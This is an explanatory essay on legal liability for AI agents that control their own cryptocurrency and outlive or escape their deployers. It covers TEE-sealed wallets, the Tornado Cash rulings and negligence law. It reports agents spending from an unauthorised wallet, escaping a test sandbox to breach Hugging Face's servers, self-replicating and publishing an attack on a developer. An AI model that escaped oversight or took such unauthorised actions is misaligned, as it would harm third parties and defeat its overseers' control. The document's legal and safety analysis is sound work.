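# Legal liability for AI agents that outlive or escape their deployers

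## AI agents that hold their own money, and how deployers lose them

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as browsing websites, running code, buying services and sending payments. Its deployer is the person or organisation that puts it into operation. Its developer, often a different company, built the model or software it runs on. When an agent causes someone a loss, that person would ordinarily seek compensation from the deployer or developer. This becomes harder if the agent controls its own money and keeps running after the deployer has died, closed down, walked away or lost control of it.

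Agents that do all of this do not exist yet, but most of the parts do. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into another company's servers.

### What a claim for compensation needs

Someone who sues for damages needs a defendant the law recognises, a ground for blame, and assets that a court can reach.

The defendant has to be a legal person, meaning a human or an organisation that the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Legal persons include companies but not AI agents. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that legal systems do not treat AI software as an independent legal actor and usually attribute liability to developers, deployers or operators. It gives the example of a Florida lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, in which a federal judge in 2025 let product liability claims go forward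 against the developers of a chatbot. Because an agent is not a legal person, it also cannot own anything. An agent may be the only one able to move the money in a wallet, but the owner of that money, if it has one, is a human or an organisation.

A ground for blame is the reason a particular defendant should pay for a particular loss. The defendant may have meant to cause harm, or taken less care than a reasonable person would have (negligence). Some product liability rules also make the seller of a defective product pay without proof of carelessness.

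A claimant who wins a damages case gets a court judgment ordering the defendant to pay a sum, but still has to collect it. If the defendant does not pay, the claimant has to go back and ask for enforcement, in which an officer seizes property or the court orders a bank to hand over the balance of an account. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when there are too few assets to pay the award, or none that anyone can reach. Limited liability makes this more common because shareholders, outside exceptional cases, are not personally liable for a company's debts.

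Suppose a company with $2,000 in the bank launches an agent whose wallet later holds $400,000, and the agent causes a loss of $300,000. The claimant sues the company and wins in full but collects only $2,000, and the shareholders owe nothing. The wallet holds more than enough to cover the rest, but the claimant can recover it only if somebody can get the money out.

### How an agent can hold money

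A bank knows its customers and can block an account on a court's order, but a cryptocurrency wallet has no such intermediary. The funds sit at an address on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. The network accepts any transfer validly signed with the address's private key, a secret number, and does not check who or what used the key. Qu and colleagues add that the network's rules give nobody a way to disable a wallet, which is why wallets suit software that has no identity to show a bank.

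The crudest way to give an agent money is to put a private key where the agent can read it. The deployer then normally has a copy too. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a following on the social network X, was set up this way. According to Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free*, both the chatbot and its creator held the account and the key, so outsiders could not tell which of them was acting. This arrangement causes a claimant relatively little difficulty, because a court can order the human who has the key to use it.

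*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) calls relying on key possession alone a poor fit for autonomous agents, because whoever has the key has unilateral control. It instead recommends delegated authority, with spending caps, time limits, lists of approved recipients, human approval above a threshold, and a way to revoke the agent's access in an emergency. A deployer who sets up a wallet this way can still stop the agent's spending.

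A stricter arrangement uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. A program inside it can generate a private key and sign with it without ever releasing it. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes a commercial service, Turnkey, in which outside software can only request signatures and the program inside the TEE can check each request against limits on value and destination. Turnkey keeps the key from the agent, but the same hardware will keep a key from the deployer if the agent's own program runs inside the TEE and nobody has built in a way to extract the key. The result is agent-held assets, meaning assets whose private keys only the agent can use.

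An agent also has to pay its running costs, mainly servers and access to a language model. Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, describes a marketplace called Conway Cloud that sells both for stablecoin (cryptocurrency designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar), with no account or identity check. The same project offers a template agent, the Automaton, which monitors its wallet, cuts its spending when the balance runs low and stops running when it reaches zero. Under the instructions for Conway Research's *Automaton*, a person still runs the set-up, in which the software generates a wallet and asks for a name, a starting prompt and the creator's address. The project's creator also mentions buying more physical servers for the marketplace, so a person still provides the servers that the agent rents.

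*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, disputes the claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. It argues that a wallet only provides automation, because the agent can pay without asking anyone but operators can still shut down the model or the servers it runs on. That seems right about control over the agent, but operators may not control the money. If the host switches off a machine that held the only copy of the wallet's key, the agent stops and the funds stay at their address, where nobody can move them. Stopping an agent can therefore make it harder for people with claims against it to get paid.

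### The deployer disappears

A deployer can disappear in several ways, which the law treats differently. When a human deployer dies, claims go against the estate. An executor gathers the assets, pays the debts and distributes what is left to the heirs. When a company dissolves, it stops being a legal person, but many legal systems give creditors a limited time to claim or allow a court to revive the company. In bankruptcy, an official takes over the debtor's property and shares it among the creditors. That property would include the debtor's rights in an agent's wallet, but having those rights does not give the official the key needed to move the money. A deployer who loses interest in the agent can still be sued, provided the claimant can find out who the deployer was.

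Claims against estates and dissolved companies normally concern events before the death or dissolution. An agent that pays its own bills, however, could cause its first serious loss years after the heirs have spent the inheritance. There may still be grounds for blaming the deployer, who launched a dangerous system and made no arrangement for stopping it, but there is no longer a defendant to sue, and the only assets left may be those in the agent's wallet.

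How close is this? Qu and colleagues, who work at the National University of Singapore and UC Berkeley, define a "self-sovereign agent" as one that sustains its own operation without ongoing human participation, and they grade agents by how far they have got. An ordinary agent depends on a sponsor for its accounts and computing power. The next grade up pays for itself, which requires that expected revenue over some period at least match operating costs:

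E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

Here E[R] is expected revenue, and the costs on the right are for model use, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. An agent that meets this condition but depends on one machine or account still stops when the provider closes it, however much money it has. The higher grades therefore require an agent to re-establish itself elsewhere, and the highest also requires it to adapt its methods as platforms and markets change.

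In April 2026, Qu and colleagues acknowledged that no fully self-sovereign agent existed and that there was little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long under realistic conditions. They still consider such agents possible in the near term, reasoning that an agent need only be profitable in some narrow line of work, or some of the time, and that costs are falling.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in the third quarter of 2025 the leading models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves and maintaining access to computers. By May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reported that several models could copy themselves onto other machines in tests without human help. Together, the published results show that models can do the separate tasks needed to survive unaided. They do not yet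 show that a model can cover its own costs month after month with no one supporting it, which is the ability the vanished-deployer case depends on.

### The deployer gives up control on purpose

In one documented, small-scale case, deployers deliberately gave up control of an agent. A group from the AI company Nous Research and two blockchain projects, Teleport and Flashbots, released TEE_HEE on X. Phala's *truth of AI Agent* dates the launch to 29 October 2024. The agent had its own X account and could send and receive ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. The builders wanted to prove that no human was writing its posts, and a promise not to interfere would not have been enough, because people cannot choose to forget a password they know.

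The builders therefore ran the agent inside a TEE. The program generated the Ethereum key inside the sealed hardware and never released it. The X account took more work because a human had to open it. The builders gave the program the login details for the X account and an email account. The program then changed both passwords to new ones that only it had and removed every other way to access the accounts. The hardware also produced a signed certificate, called a remote attestation, which outsiders could compare with the published code to check what was running.

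Nous Research calls the result "provably-exclusive" control, and the claim looks fair for the credentials. The agent was much less independent in other respects. Humans wrote the code, supplied the accounts and started the machine. The language model ran outside the sealed hardware, through a service called OpenRouter, which the builders had to trust to relay the model's answers faithfully. There was only one machine, and the builders noted that they could unplug it. They also set the program to print the account credentials to a log seven days after launch, so that a human administrator could take the account back. It is not clear that the administrator could also recover the ether, since, according to the same description, the Ethereum key never leaves the hardware.

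Had TEE_HEE caused a loss during that week, the claimant would have had defendants. Organisations put their names to the project, and its creators signed it with their online handles. There would have been something to blame them for as well, because handing over the keys was a considered decision that they explained in public. What would have failed is access to the agent-held assets. A court can order people to hand over a key, but these people had arranged not to have it, and the order would have achieved nothing until a release date, if there was one. (US courts have met a related problem in Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service that ran partly on code its authors could no longer change.)

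A claimant could still pursue the deployer's own property, but a careful deployer could launch the agent through a company with almost no assets. Where the profits go may matter more. Qu and colleagues distinguish agents that keep all their earnings in independent wallets, agents that share a wallet with the person who launched them, and agents that keep a private wallet but pass on part of any surplus as a kind of tax. They expect the two profit-sharing arrangements to appear first, because those pay the people who build them. When money flows back to a human, a claimant can pursue the recipient. Fully independent wallets would appeal more to experimenters and ideologues, some of whom may release agents anonymously, leaving claimants with neither a known defendant nor money they can reach.

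### The agent leaves the limits set for it

In this case, the deployer is present, solvent and trying to keep control of the agent. This case has by far the strongest evidence of the three.

In a minor incident on 26 June 2026, an OpenAI research model was updating a cryptocurrency trading app and needed tokens to pay fees on a test network. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that the model failed to get free tokens, then spent some from a wallet it had no permission to use. The tokens had little real-world value.

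Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, the evaluation group METR assessed the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded, in the words of its *Progress Report* (2026), that such agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge. It also found, as quoted in Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, that agents of that period could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR warned that this could change rapidly.

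Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was breached four months later and was the first to disclose the incident publicly. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with its public models and datasets. It had told law enforcement, and it did not know which model was behind the attack.

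On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. It had been testing their ability to exploit software flaws, with the usual refusals reduced, in an internal environment meant to have no open internet access. The models escaped and searched Hugging Face's systems for the test's answers. OpenAI's fuller account of 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributes the breach mainly to one research model that the company never meant to release, and describes many copies of it working together through an improvised message board. These agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained limited private data. Agents running on a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI calls all this "dangerous actions that no human directed".

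The intrusion was outside OpenAI's control only briefly. Hugging Face stopped the activity on its own servers, and OpenAI began halting the test runs on 19 July, then deactivated the research model and restricted access to it. The agents were seeking test answers, not money, so we can learn about escape from the incident but little about agents that fund themselves.

For a claimant, two of the three requirements look satisfied, since OpenAI is a legal person and has a great deal of money. But according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, outsiders learned that OpenAI was the right defendant only five days after the victim disclosed the breach, and only because OpenAI told them. A deployer with less to lose might not have disclosed its role.

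The hard part is establishing grounds for blame. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Some of the agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorised, but carried on. Such a statement would be damning from a human employee, but software has no intent that a court can attribute to anyone, so a claimant has to show that people were at fault in what they did or failed to do.

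Some evidence could support a negligence claim that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, and that some early signals should have prompted a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI monitored models' written reasoning elsewhere, but not in this test. It later estimated that the current version of that monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In OpenAI's favour, it had tested the sealed environment beforehand, and the agents escaped through flaws that nobody had known about.

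Criminal law has a similar difficulty. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the London law firm Mishcon de Reya finds the UK's 1990 computer misuse statute less straightforward to apply if the complaint is that someone negligently or recklessly let a system loose, and sees a possible gap in the law there.

Hugging Face avoided the question of fault in its first public demands. Delangue asked OpenAI to release the records of what the agents had done and to commit $100 million of computing power, so that Hugging Face's users could build cyber defences. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* noted at the time that neither demand was a lawsuit.

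## Can code that nobody controls be sanctioned? The Tornado Cash rulings

Many legal tools, such as seizure, freezing and confiscation, act on property. TEE_HEE's builders arranged for only the agent to have the key to its money. Deployers who do this can argue that a thing nobody can control is nobody's property, so laws that act on property do not apply to it.

In two lawsuits over Tornado Cash, a service that hides the trail of cryptocurrency payments, US courts considered whether code that nobody controls can be sanctioned. The users who brought the leading case argued in their *Tornado Cash Summary Judgment Reply* (2023) that the Treasury had not explained how open-source programs "which no one can own or control" could be property under the sanctions laws. The Blockchain Association (2023), a trade group, supported the challengers in the other lawsuit. In November 2024 a federal appeals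 court agreed with the users. The dispute was about economic sanctions, not AI or compensation, but the court had to decide what makes something property, and claimants who want an agent's assets will face the same question.

### How Tornado Cash works

Every transfer on a public blockchain is visible to everyone, so anyone who learns who owns an address can see that owner's payment history. Tornado Cash makes transfers hard to trace by using smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that run as written when someone calls them. A smart contract has its own address and can hold money.

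Judge Don Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, illustrates the process with a pool for deposits of 100 ether. A user sends 100 ether to the pool's address and receives a secret password. Later the user presents the password from a new address, the program checks it, and the pool sends 100 ether there. Because every deposit is the same size, an observer cannot tell which deposit belongs to which withdrawal, provided enough people use the pool. With one user the link is obvious, with five there are five candidates, and with thousands the link is very hard to trace.

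Withdrawing requires a network fee, paid in ether. A new address has no ether, and sending some there in advance would recreate the link that the user wanted to hide. Third parties called relayers therefore pay the fee and deduct it, plus a charge of their own, from the withdrawal. If the fee on a 100-ether withdrawal is 1 ether and the relayer charges 2, the user receives 97. A separate smart contract keeps a register of relayers. For most relayed withdrawals, it also collects a charge from the relayer and pays it to people who have locked up a token called TORN in order to vote. Much of the later argument about who profits from Tornado Cash concerned this small charge on relayers.

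The developers, including Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov, put the first contracts on the Ethereum blockchain in 2019 and could at first update the pools. In 2020 they irreversibly gave up that power in what they called a "trusted setup ceremony", in which more than 1,100 people took part. After it, at least 20 contracts, including the pools, were immutable, meaning that nobody, not even the developers, could change or remove them.

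The developers then announced a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a group governed through smart contracts, in which TORN holders can vote. The DAO can start new projects and change some optional features, but it has no power over the pools.

### What the Treasury blocked

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that runs economic sanctions, put Tornado Cash on its blacklist on 8 August 2022. The entry covered the website, 37 smart contracts and a donation address. *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer* (Levin, McDonald and colleagues) puts the alleged laundering at more than $7 billion, including over $455 million that North Korea's Lazarus Group had stolen. In November 2022 OFAC replaced the entry with one that listed 53 Ethereum addresses and added support for North Korea as a reason for the sanctions.

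OFAC relied mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. In a declared emergency, the act lets the President block "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". OFAC therefore had to identify a foreign person or organisation and property in which that person or organisation had an interest. It described Tornado Cash as an organisation made up of the founders, other developers and the DAO, and treated the smart contracts as that organisation's property. The listing did not cover the founders, developers or DAO members as individuals. OFAC sanctioned Semenov separately in August 2023, and US prosecutors charged Storm and Semenov with crimes.

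The sanctions made it unlawful for Americans to use the pools, but the pools kept running. Three of the users who sued said their ether was stuck in the pools. OFAC said people could apply for a licence to retrieve such funds, and that anyone could still interact with the published code as long as they did not use it for transactions.

### The trial courts side with the Treasury

Six Tornado Cash users sued in Texas in September 2022, with funding from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. A month later, the cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center and others brought a similar case in Florida.

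Judge Robert Pitman of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas ruled for the Treasury in his *Order* (2023). He started from the rule that, in national security matters, an agency's application of its own regulations stands unless it is plainly inconsistent with them. This strongly favoured the government, because the users had to show that OFAC's reading was untenable, not just that a better one existed.

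OFAC's regulations let it sanction an "association", which Pitman read in its ordinary sense of people who have combined for a common purpose. He found that the founders, developers and DAO fit that definition because between them they had advertised jobs, kept a fund to pay contributors and set the terms on which relayers earned money. The users objected that many TORN holders had never voted or agreed to anything. Pitman answered that a corporation exists even though many of its shareholders never vote.

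The regulations define property to include "contracts of any nature whatsoever". Pitman treated the smart contracts as unilateral contracts, in which one side makes an open offer and anyone can accept it by doing what the offer asks. He gave the example of a vending machine, a comparison the users had made themselves. It made no difference to him that nobody could alter these smart contracts.

Pitman found that Tornado Cash had an interest in the contracts because its DAO earned a regular income from relayers, which about 84% of transactions used. The users argued that a power company profits from hot weather without having a property interest in the weather. Pitman thought the comparison misleading, since a power company does own the equipment that makes the power. The users also warned that the government could next ban any "abstract and ownerless" idea. Pitman answered that this assumed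 the contracts had no owner, which the users still had to prove.

The Florida court also upheld the sanctions in October 2023. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Government Blocking of "Tornado Cash" Cryptocurrency-Related Service Was Legal* reproduces the part of Judge T. Kent Wetherell's opinion on freedom of association. Coin Center and the other plaintiffs argued that the sanctions took away the tool they used to donate privately. Wetherell found no constitutional right to a particular payment service, and noted that one plaintiff had described Tornado Cash as part of a "regular rotation of privacy tools". He also rejected the plaintiffs' other claims.

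### The appeals court reverses

The Texas users appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. While the appeal was pending, the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), which ended the forty-year-old practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now have to find the best reading themselves. Writing for a three-judge panel on 26 November 2024, Willett held that Pitman had been wrong to give special weight to OFAC's definition of property.

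Congress had not defined "property" in the act, so Willett looked up the word's ordinary meaning in dictionaries, several of them from around 1977. They all defined property as something a person can own. The Treasury used much the same definition in its brief, though it added that ownership need not mean total control. Willett accepted this but replied that ownership requires "some dominion". Owning a thing includes the right to keep other people from using it, which the Supreme Court has called one of the most essential property rights.

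The pools fail this test because nobody has been able to change them, take them down or turn a user away since the 2020 ceremony. Willett added that the North Korean hackers could withdraw their money even with the sanctions in force.

The Treasury fell back on OFAC's regulation, which has a long list of things that count as property. Willett found that everything on the list, from money and mortgages to patents, can be owned. Judges usually interpret the general words in a list by the specific ones, so "any other property" at the end could not include things that nobody can own.

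Willett concluded that the pools were not contracts either, although programmers call them smart contracts. A contract needs at least two parties. If an operator controls a mixing program, a user can make a contract with the operator and the program can carry it out. Nobody controls an immutable program, so the user has no one to make an agreement with. Willett also rejected the comparison to a vending machine, because a vending machine has an owner who can restock, move or unplug it. Even if the developers had once made the public an offer, they withdrew it when they gave up control. Some states, including Tennessee and Arizona, have laws that make contracts valid when smart contracts carry them out. Willett read these laws as covering deals between two willing parties who use software, not deals with the software itself.

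Finally, the Treasury suggested that the pools were "services". Willett defined a service as human effort, such as labour or advice, and saw the pools as tools that people use to provide one. He acknowledged the "real-world downsides of certain uncontrollable technology" escaping sanctions, but left it to Congress to change the law, which predates the modern internet.

*Loper Bright* helped the users, but the outcome may not have depended on it, since Willett found that the Treasury would lose even under its own definitions. The two courts' views of immutability mattered more. Pitman saw it as a technical feature of something Tornado Cash had made and still earned money from, while Willett thought it ended any ownership.

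### Does losing control end ownership?

People often own things they cannot control. A shipping company may still own a vessel on the seabed, and someone who loses the key to a wallet does not ordinarily stop owning the coins in it. So the fact that nobody can operate the pools is not enough to show that nobody owns them. Willett's decision is better supported by the fact that the developers deliberately left the pools open to everybody. No one claims a right to keep others out, or could enforce one. This is a good reason to say that the code has no owner, but it is harder to apply to a wallet, which shuts out everyone without the key.

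Willett's remark that the sanctions failed to stop North Korea is weaker. Sanctions work by forbidding people to deal with a target, so they always depend on people who obey the law. These sanctions had some effect on the six users, who sued to have them lifted.

The dispute over fees is harder to decide. Willett held that Tornado Cash earned nothing from the immutable pools because the charge on relayers came from a separate, changeable contract. The Treasury had also not shown that any foreigner had locked up TORN to collect that charge. This describes the software accurately, but the relayers have business only because people use the pools, and Pitman's view that the DAO profits from the whole arrangement seems to describe the economics better. The appeals court did not need to resolve this disagreement, because once it held that the pools were not property, it did not matter who had an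 interest in them.

### What happened next

The Treasury did not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision. On 18 March 2025, it asked Pitman to limit the judgment to the immutable contracts and send the rest back to the department, or else to pause the case while the department took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list. *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*, a statement by the DeFi Education Fund, describes this request. The fund is an advocacy group that had supported the users in court.

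Three days later, the U.S. Department of the Treasury told Pitman in its *Notice* (2025) that it had removed Tornado Cash from the blacklist. The department presented the removal as its own choice, saying it had used its discretion and referring to "novel legal and policy issues", as quoted in the law firm Venable's commentary *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025). Semenov stayed on the list under the North Korea programme.

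The Treasury then argued that there was nothing left for Pitman to decide. On 28 April 2025 Pitman rejected that argument and ruled for the users. Bitcoinist's *Crypto Privacy Victory* reports that Pitman noted the Treasury had not promised to leave Tornado Cash alone and might impose the same sanctions again. Pitman declared the listing unlawful, set it aside and permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing it.

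The Florida case ended before the Eleventh Circuit, which hears appeals from Florida, could issue a second and perhaps conflicting appellate opinion. Both sides asked the court to end the case, but for different reasons. The Block's *US Appeals Court allows battle over Tornado Cash sanctions to come to an end* (2025) explains that the government thought the delisting had left nothing to decide, while the plaintiffs thought this would be true only once the Texas judgment was final. The court granted the request in July 2025. CryptoSlate's *US Court vacates Tornado Cash sanctions ruling, orders Florida case dismissal* adds that the court vacated Wetherell's ruling, so the main decision in the Treasury's favour outside Texas no longer stands. The Fifth Circuit's reasoning binds the federal trial courts in its three states, but judges elsewhere can choose whether to follow it.

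Some members of Congress have tried to take up Willett's invitation. Senator Jack Reed submitted an amendment to the GENIUS Act, a bill on stablecoins, to let the President use sanctions powers against smart contracts directly. Coin Center's *An amendment to the GENIUS act would give the President unchecked power* objects that this would let a president ban Americans from using a program with no connection to any sanctioned foreigner. Representative Sean Casten offered an amendment to H.R. 3633 that, according to Congress.wiki's *Special Rule 119 HR 3633*, would explicitly authorize sanctions on decentralized smart contracts. Congress could pass such a law without classifying the code as property, because the Fifth Circuit interpreted only that word in one statute and did not find that the Constitution protects uncontrolled software.

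### What the court left undecided

The decision covers only the immutable contracts. Tornado Cash also uses changeable ones, such as the register of relayers and the contract through which TORN holders vote. Willett observed that developers can disconnect such contracts, and Levin and colleagues conclude that OFAC may still be able to sanction them.

Willett also took no position on whether Tornado Cash is an "entity" or whether it has an "interest" in the pools. Judge Edith Jones, another member of the panel, was sceptical at the hearing and, according to the DeFi Education Fund, asked whether everyone in the courtroom who wore a Rolex formed a "Rolex entity". The fund itself argues that no organisation runs the pools, because they would keep working if the developers and the DAO disappeared. This shows that nobody runs the pools, but people could still have formed an organisation, and Pitman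 had evidence of one that hired and paid people.

The TORN tokens look like property under Willett's own test because people buy, sell and hold them to the exclusion of others, although the Treasury would still have to show a foreign interest in particular tokens. The decision does not protect the people behind Tornado Cash. Willett contrasted the software with the "rogue persons and entities who abuse it", whom the government can still sanction. Other areas of law determine whether DAO members are personally liable for what a DAO does.

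### Applying the test to an AI agent

An agent is a bundle of different things, and the Fifth Circuit's test gives different answers for them.

The wallet balance, the part a claimant most wants, is probably property. The wallet's private key keeps other people out, a feature the pools lacked. Willett also gave money as an example of something people can own, and called the ether that North Korean hackers had put in the pools "their assets".

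The test is whether someone *can* own a thing, and coins do not change their nature when an agent receives them. They were property when a customer paid them in and will be property again when the agent spends them, so it would be odd if they were not property in between. A deployer who had sealed the key inside a trusted execution environment could argue that no legal person can now exclude anyone from the coins, but that would not make them impossible to own. If the deployer is dead and left no heirs, the coins might have no current owner, but they would still be ownable.

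Sanctions law might also fail to reach the wallet because it requires a foreign interest. An agent that an American launched and abandoned may have no connection to any foreigner. If a foreign deployer takes a share of the agent's profits, Pitman's broad reading of "interest" would probably cover it, but the Fifth Circuit never ruled on that reading. Even a successful listing would only bar people under US jurisdiction from dealing with the wallet. Exchanges and server companies might refuse the agent's money, which could stop it from operating, but the coins would stay where they were and the injured person would receive nothing. Forfeiture, in which the government takes the property, is a separate procedure.

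The model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which developers store as files. A developer that keeps the weights private can exclude others from them, so they pass the test. Published weights are a harder case because the developer cannot recall copies that strangers have downloaded, and in that respect they resemble the Tornado Cash code. But an agent that runs its own model depends on the copies on a few particular machines, whose owners can delete them. Removing any one of the privately owned computers that run Ethereum, by contrast, does not affect the pools.

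Sanctions on published weights could be challenged on a different ground. Coin Center's *Senate Attaches Controversial Crypto Sanctions Bill to Must-Pass Intelligence Legislation* points out that the 1977 act has exceptions for "transactions in information". A developer could argue that these exceptions cover sharing weights, whoever owns them. Pitman ruled for the Treasury but accepted that people could still study and teach the Tornado Cash code.

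The running process looks much more like the vending machine. It needs a computer, and the computer's owner can unplug it, even if the program is sealed inside a trusted execution environment. An agent that copies itself to other machines is harder to stop because no single owner can switch off every copy. But each copy still runs on somebody's property, so the difficulty is the practical one of finding the machines.

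If a deployer controls an agent that rents a server, the agent is a tool and the deployer is the customer, just as the operator of a changeable smart contract is the party that users deal with. If nobody is behind the agent, the host has made a deal with software, which on Willett's reasoning is not a contract. The host could presumably switch the agent off without breaching any agreement, and someone the agent had promised to pay would have no contract to sue on. The agent's work would not count as a "service" either, because it involves no human effort, though a company that sells the work to customers would still be providing one.

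*Van Loon* directly covers only the immutable contracts that an agent uses. If an agent sends stolen ether through a Tornado Cash pool, the 1977 act does not let the Treasury block the pool's code, at least in the Fifth Circuit. But the ether is still property when the agent withdraws it, using a password that entitles it to a fixed amount. To trace the ether, a claimant must work out which of thousands of withdrawals was the agent's.

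A deployer could lock an agent's funds in a custom-built immutable contract that pays only the agent's server bills. The code would then have the same protection as the Tornado Cash pools, but the coins inside would not automatically share it. If the contract also paid the deployer a cut, the deployer would own the right to those payments. Willett emphasized that the Tornado Cash pools entitled their creators to nothing.

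## Holding the people who built or released the agent liable

The Fifth Circuit held that one sanctions law did not cover the Tornado Cash pools, but the ruling did not protect the people who built them. On one view of AI agents, the person or company that launched an agent can be held liable even after giving up control of it, so a claimant does not need to sue the software or work out who owns it.

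There are good reasons to hold these people liable. Someone picks the agent's model, writes its first instructions, rents its first server and puts the first money in its wallet, and most of these steps leave records. The companies with the most capable agents are also easy to find and rich enough to pay. And losing control is a poor excuse in most accident law. A driver who parks on a hill without setting the brake is still to blame if the car rolls into someone, even though the driver isn't controlling it at the time.

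Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, defends a version of this view, arguing that AI agents largely resemble the products that tort law (the law on compensating people for wrongs other than broken contracts) already deals with, and that they require adjustments rather than a new system. One objection is that nobody can trace how an AI system caused a loss. Herbosch answers that courts face the same problem in medical cases, where it may be uncertain whether better treatment would have saved the patient.

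Whether the view holds up for an agent that has outlived or escaped its deployer depends on which ground the claimant relies on.

### Negligence

A negligence claim requires that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused a foreseeable kind of harm. With a runaway agent, people could have failed to take reasonable care when releasing it or when monitoring it afterwards.

A claim for careless release survives the deployer's loss of control, because the deployer made the mistake at launch. Harm that occurs three years later may raise problems of proof and time limits, but the delay doesn't otherwise affect the claim. A deployer who seals the agent's key in hardware and provides no way to stop the agent also makes that choice while still in control.

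Careless monitoring is different. The law does not require the impossible, so a deployer who can no longer stop the agent commits no new wrong by failing to stop it. But the claimant can usually use the same facts to argue that the deployer was careless in releasing the agent without keeping a way to stop it. A deployer who can still warn the server company or the exchanges that the agent uses could also be at fault for not doing so.

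Negligence is probably the main route in the United States. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts are unlikely under current law to hold AI companies liable without fault, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and the industry has not settled what reasonable care is. Anat Lior of Drexel University is more hopeful about proof. She says that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault without examining the car's data. This works for cars because people know how a properly built car behaves at a red light. Few people could say how often a carefully run agent breaks out of its test environment, so the inference is weaker for agents, although it should get stronger as companies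 learn to prevent escapes. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face breach, so there may soon be a public test of what counted as reasonable care in 2026.

The hardest part is foreseeability. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, points out that a developer cannot predict which error a model will make, and that a user cannot predict the route an agent will take to carry out a vague instruction. One reply, which Yao attributes to Lior, is to describe the danger more generally, since everyone knew that agents sometimes pursue goals their users did not intend, even if nobody could have predicted this particular failure. Yao accepts that this may establish a duty of care, but says it does not settle how to divide the blame among the user, the developer and anyone else involved.

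One of Yao's examples shows how the general description works. In February 2026, a software maintainer rejected a coding agent's contribution, and the agent wrote and published an attack on him. Its operator had reportedly let it blog and respond to activity on the code-hosting site GitHub, with minimal instructions, and had not read the post before it appeared. No one told the agent to attack anybody, but a court could reasonably say the operator should have foreseen that software that publishes without review might publish something damaging.

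### California bars one excuse

In 2024 Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia that its website chatbot, which had given a passenger wrong information about fares, was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay.

California has now put a similar rule in a statute, AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. Defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) cites cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide; the bill's sponsor did not have runaway agents in mind.

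The wording nevertheless suits the runaway case rather well. All three verbs are in the past tense, and the rule does not depend on whether the defendant still controlled the system when the harm occurred. A deployer who abandoned a system in 2026 would still be unable to use the excuse in 2030.

The rule does not create a new claim. The California Senate Judiciary Committee set the bill alongside the state's existing negligence law, under which people are liable for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care in managing their property. A claimant still has to prove negligence, and the section containing the rule expressly lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The deployer of an escaped agent could not argue that the agent acted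 by itself, but could still make what was always the better argument, that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do.

### Product liability

Sellers normally no longer control their products by the time the products cause harm. Product liability can still apply because it usually depends on whether the product was defective when it left the seller. For example, a manufacturer can be liable if a ladder that was defective when sold breaks in a customer's garage, even though the manufacturer no longer had any control over it.

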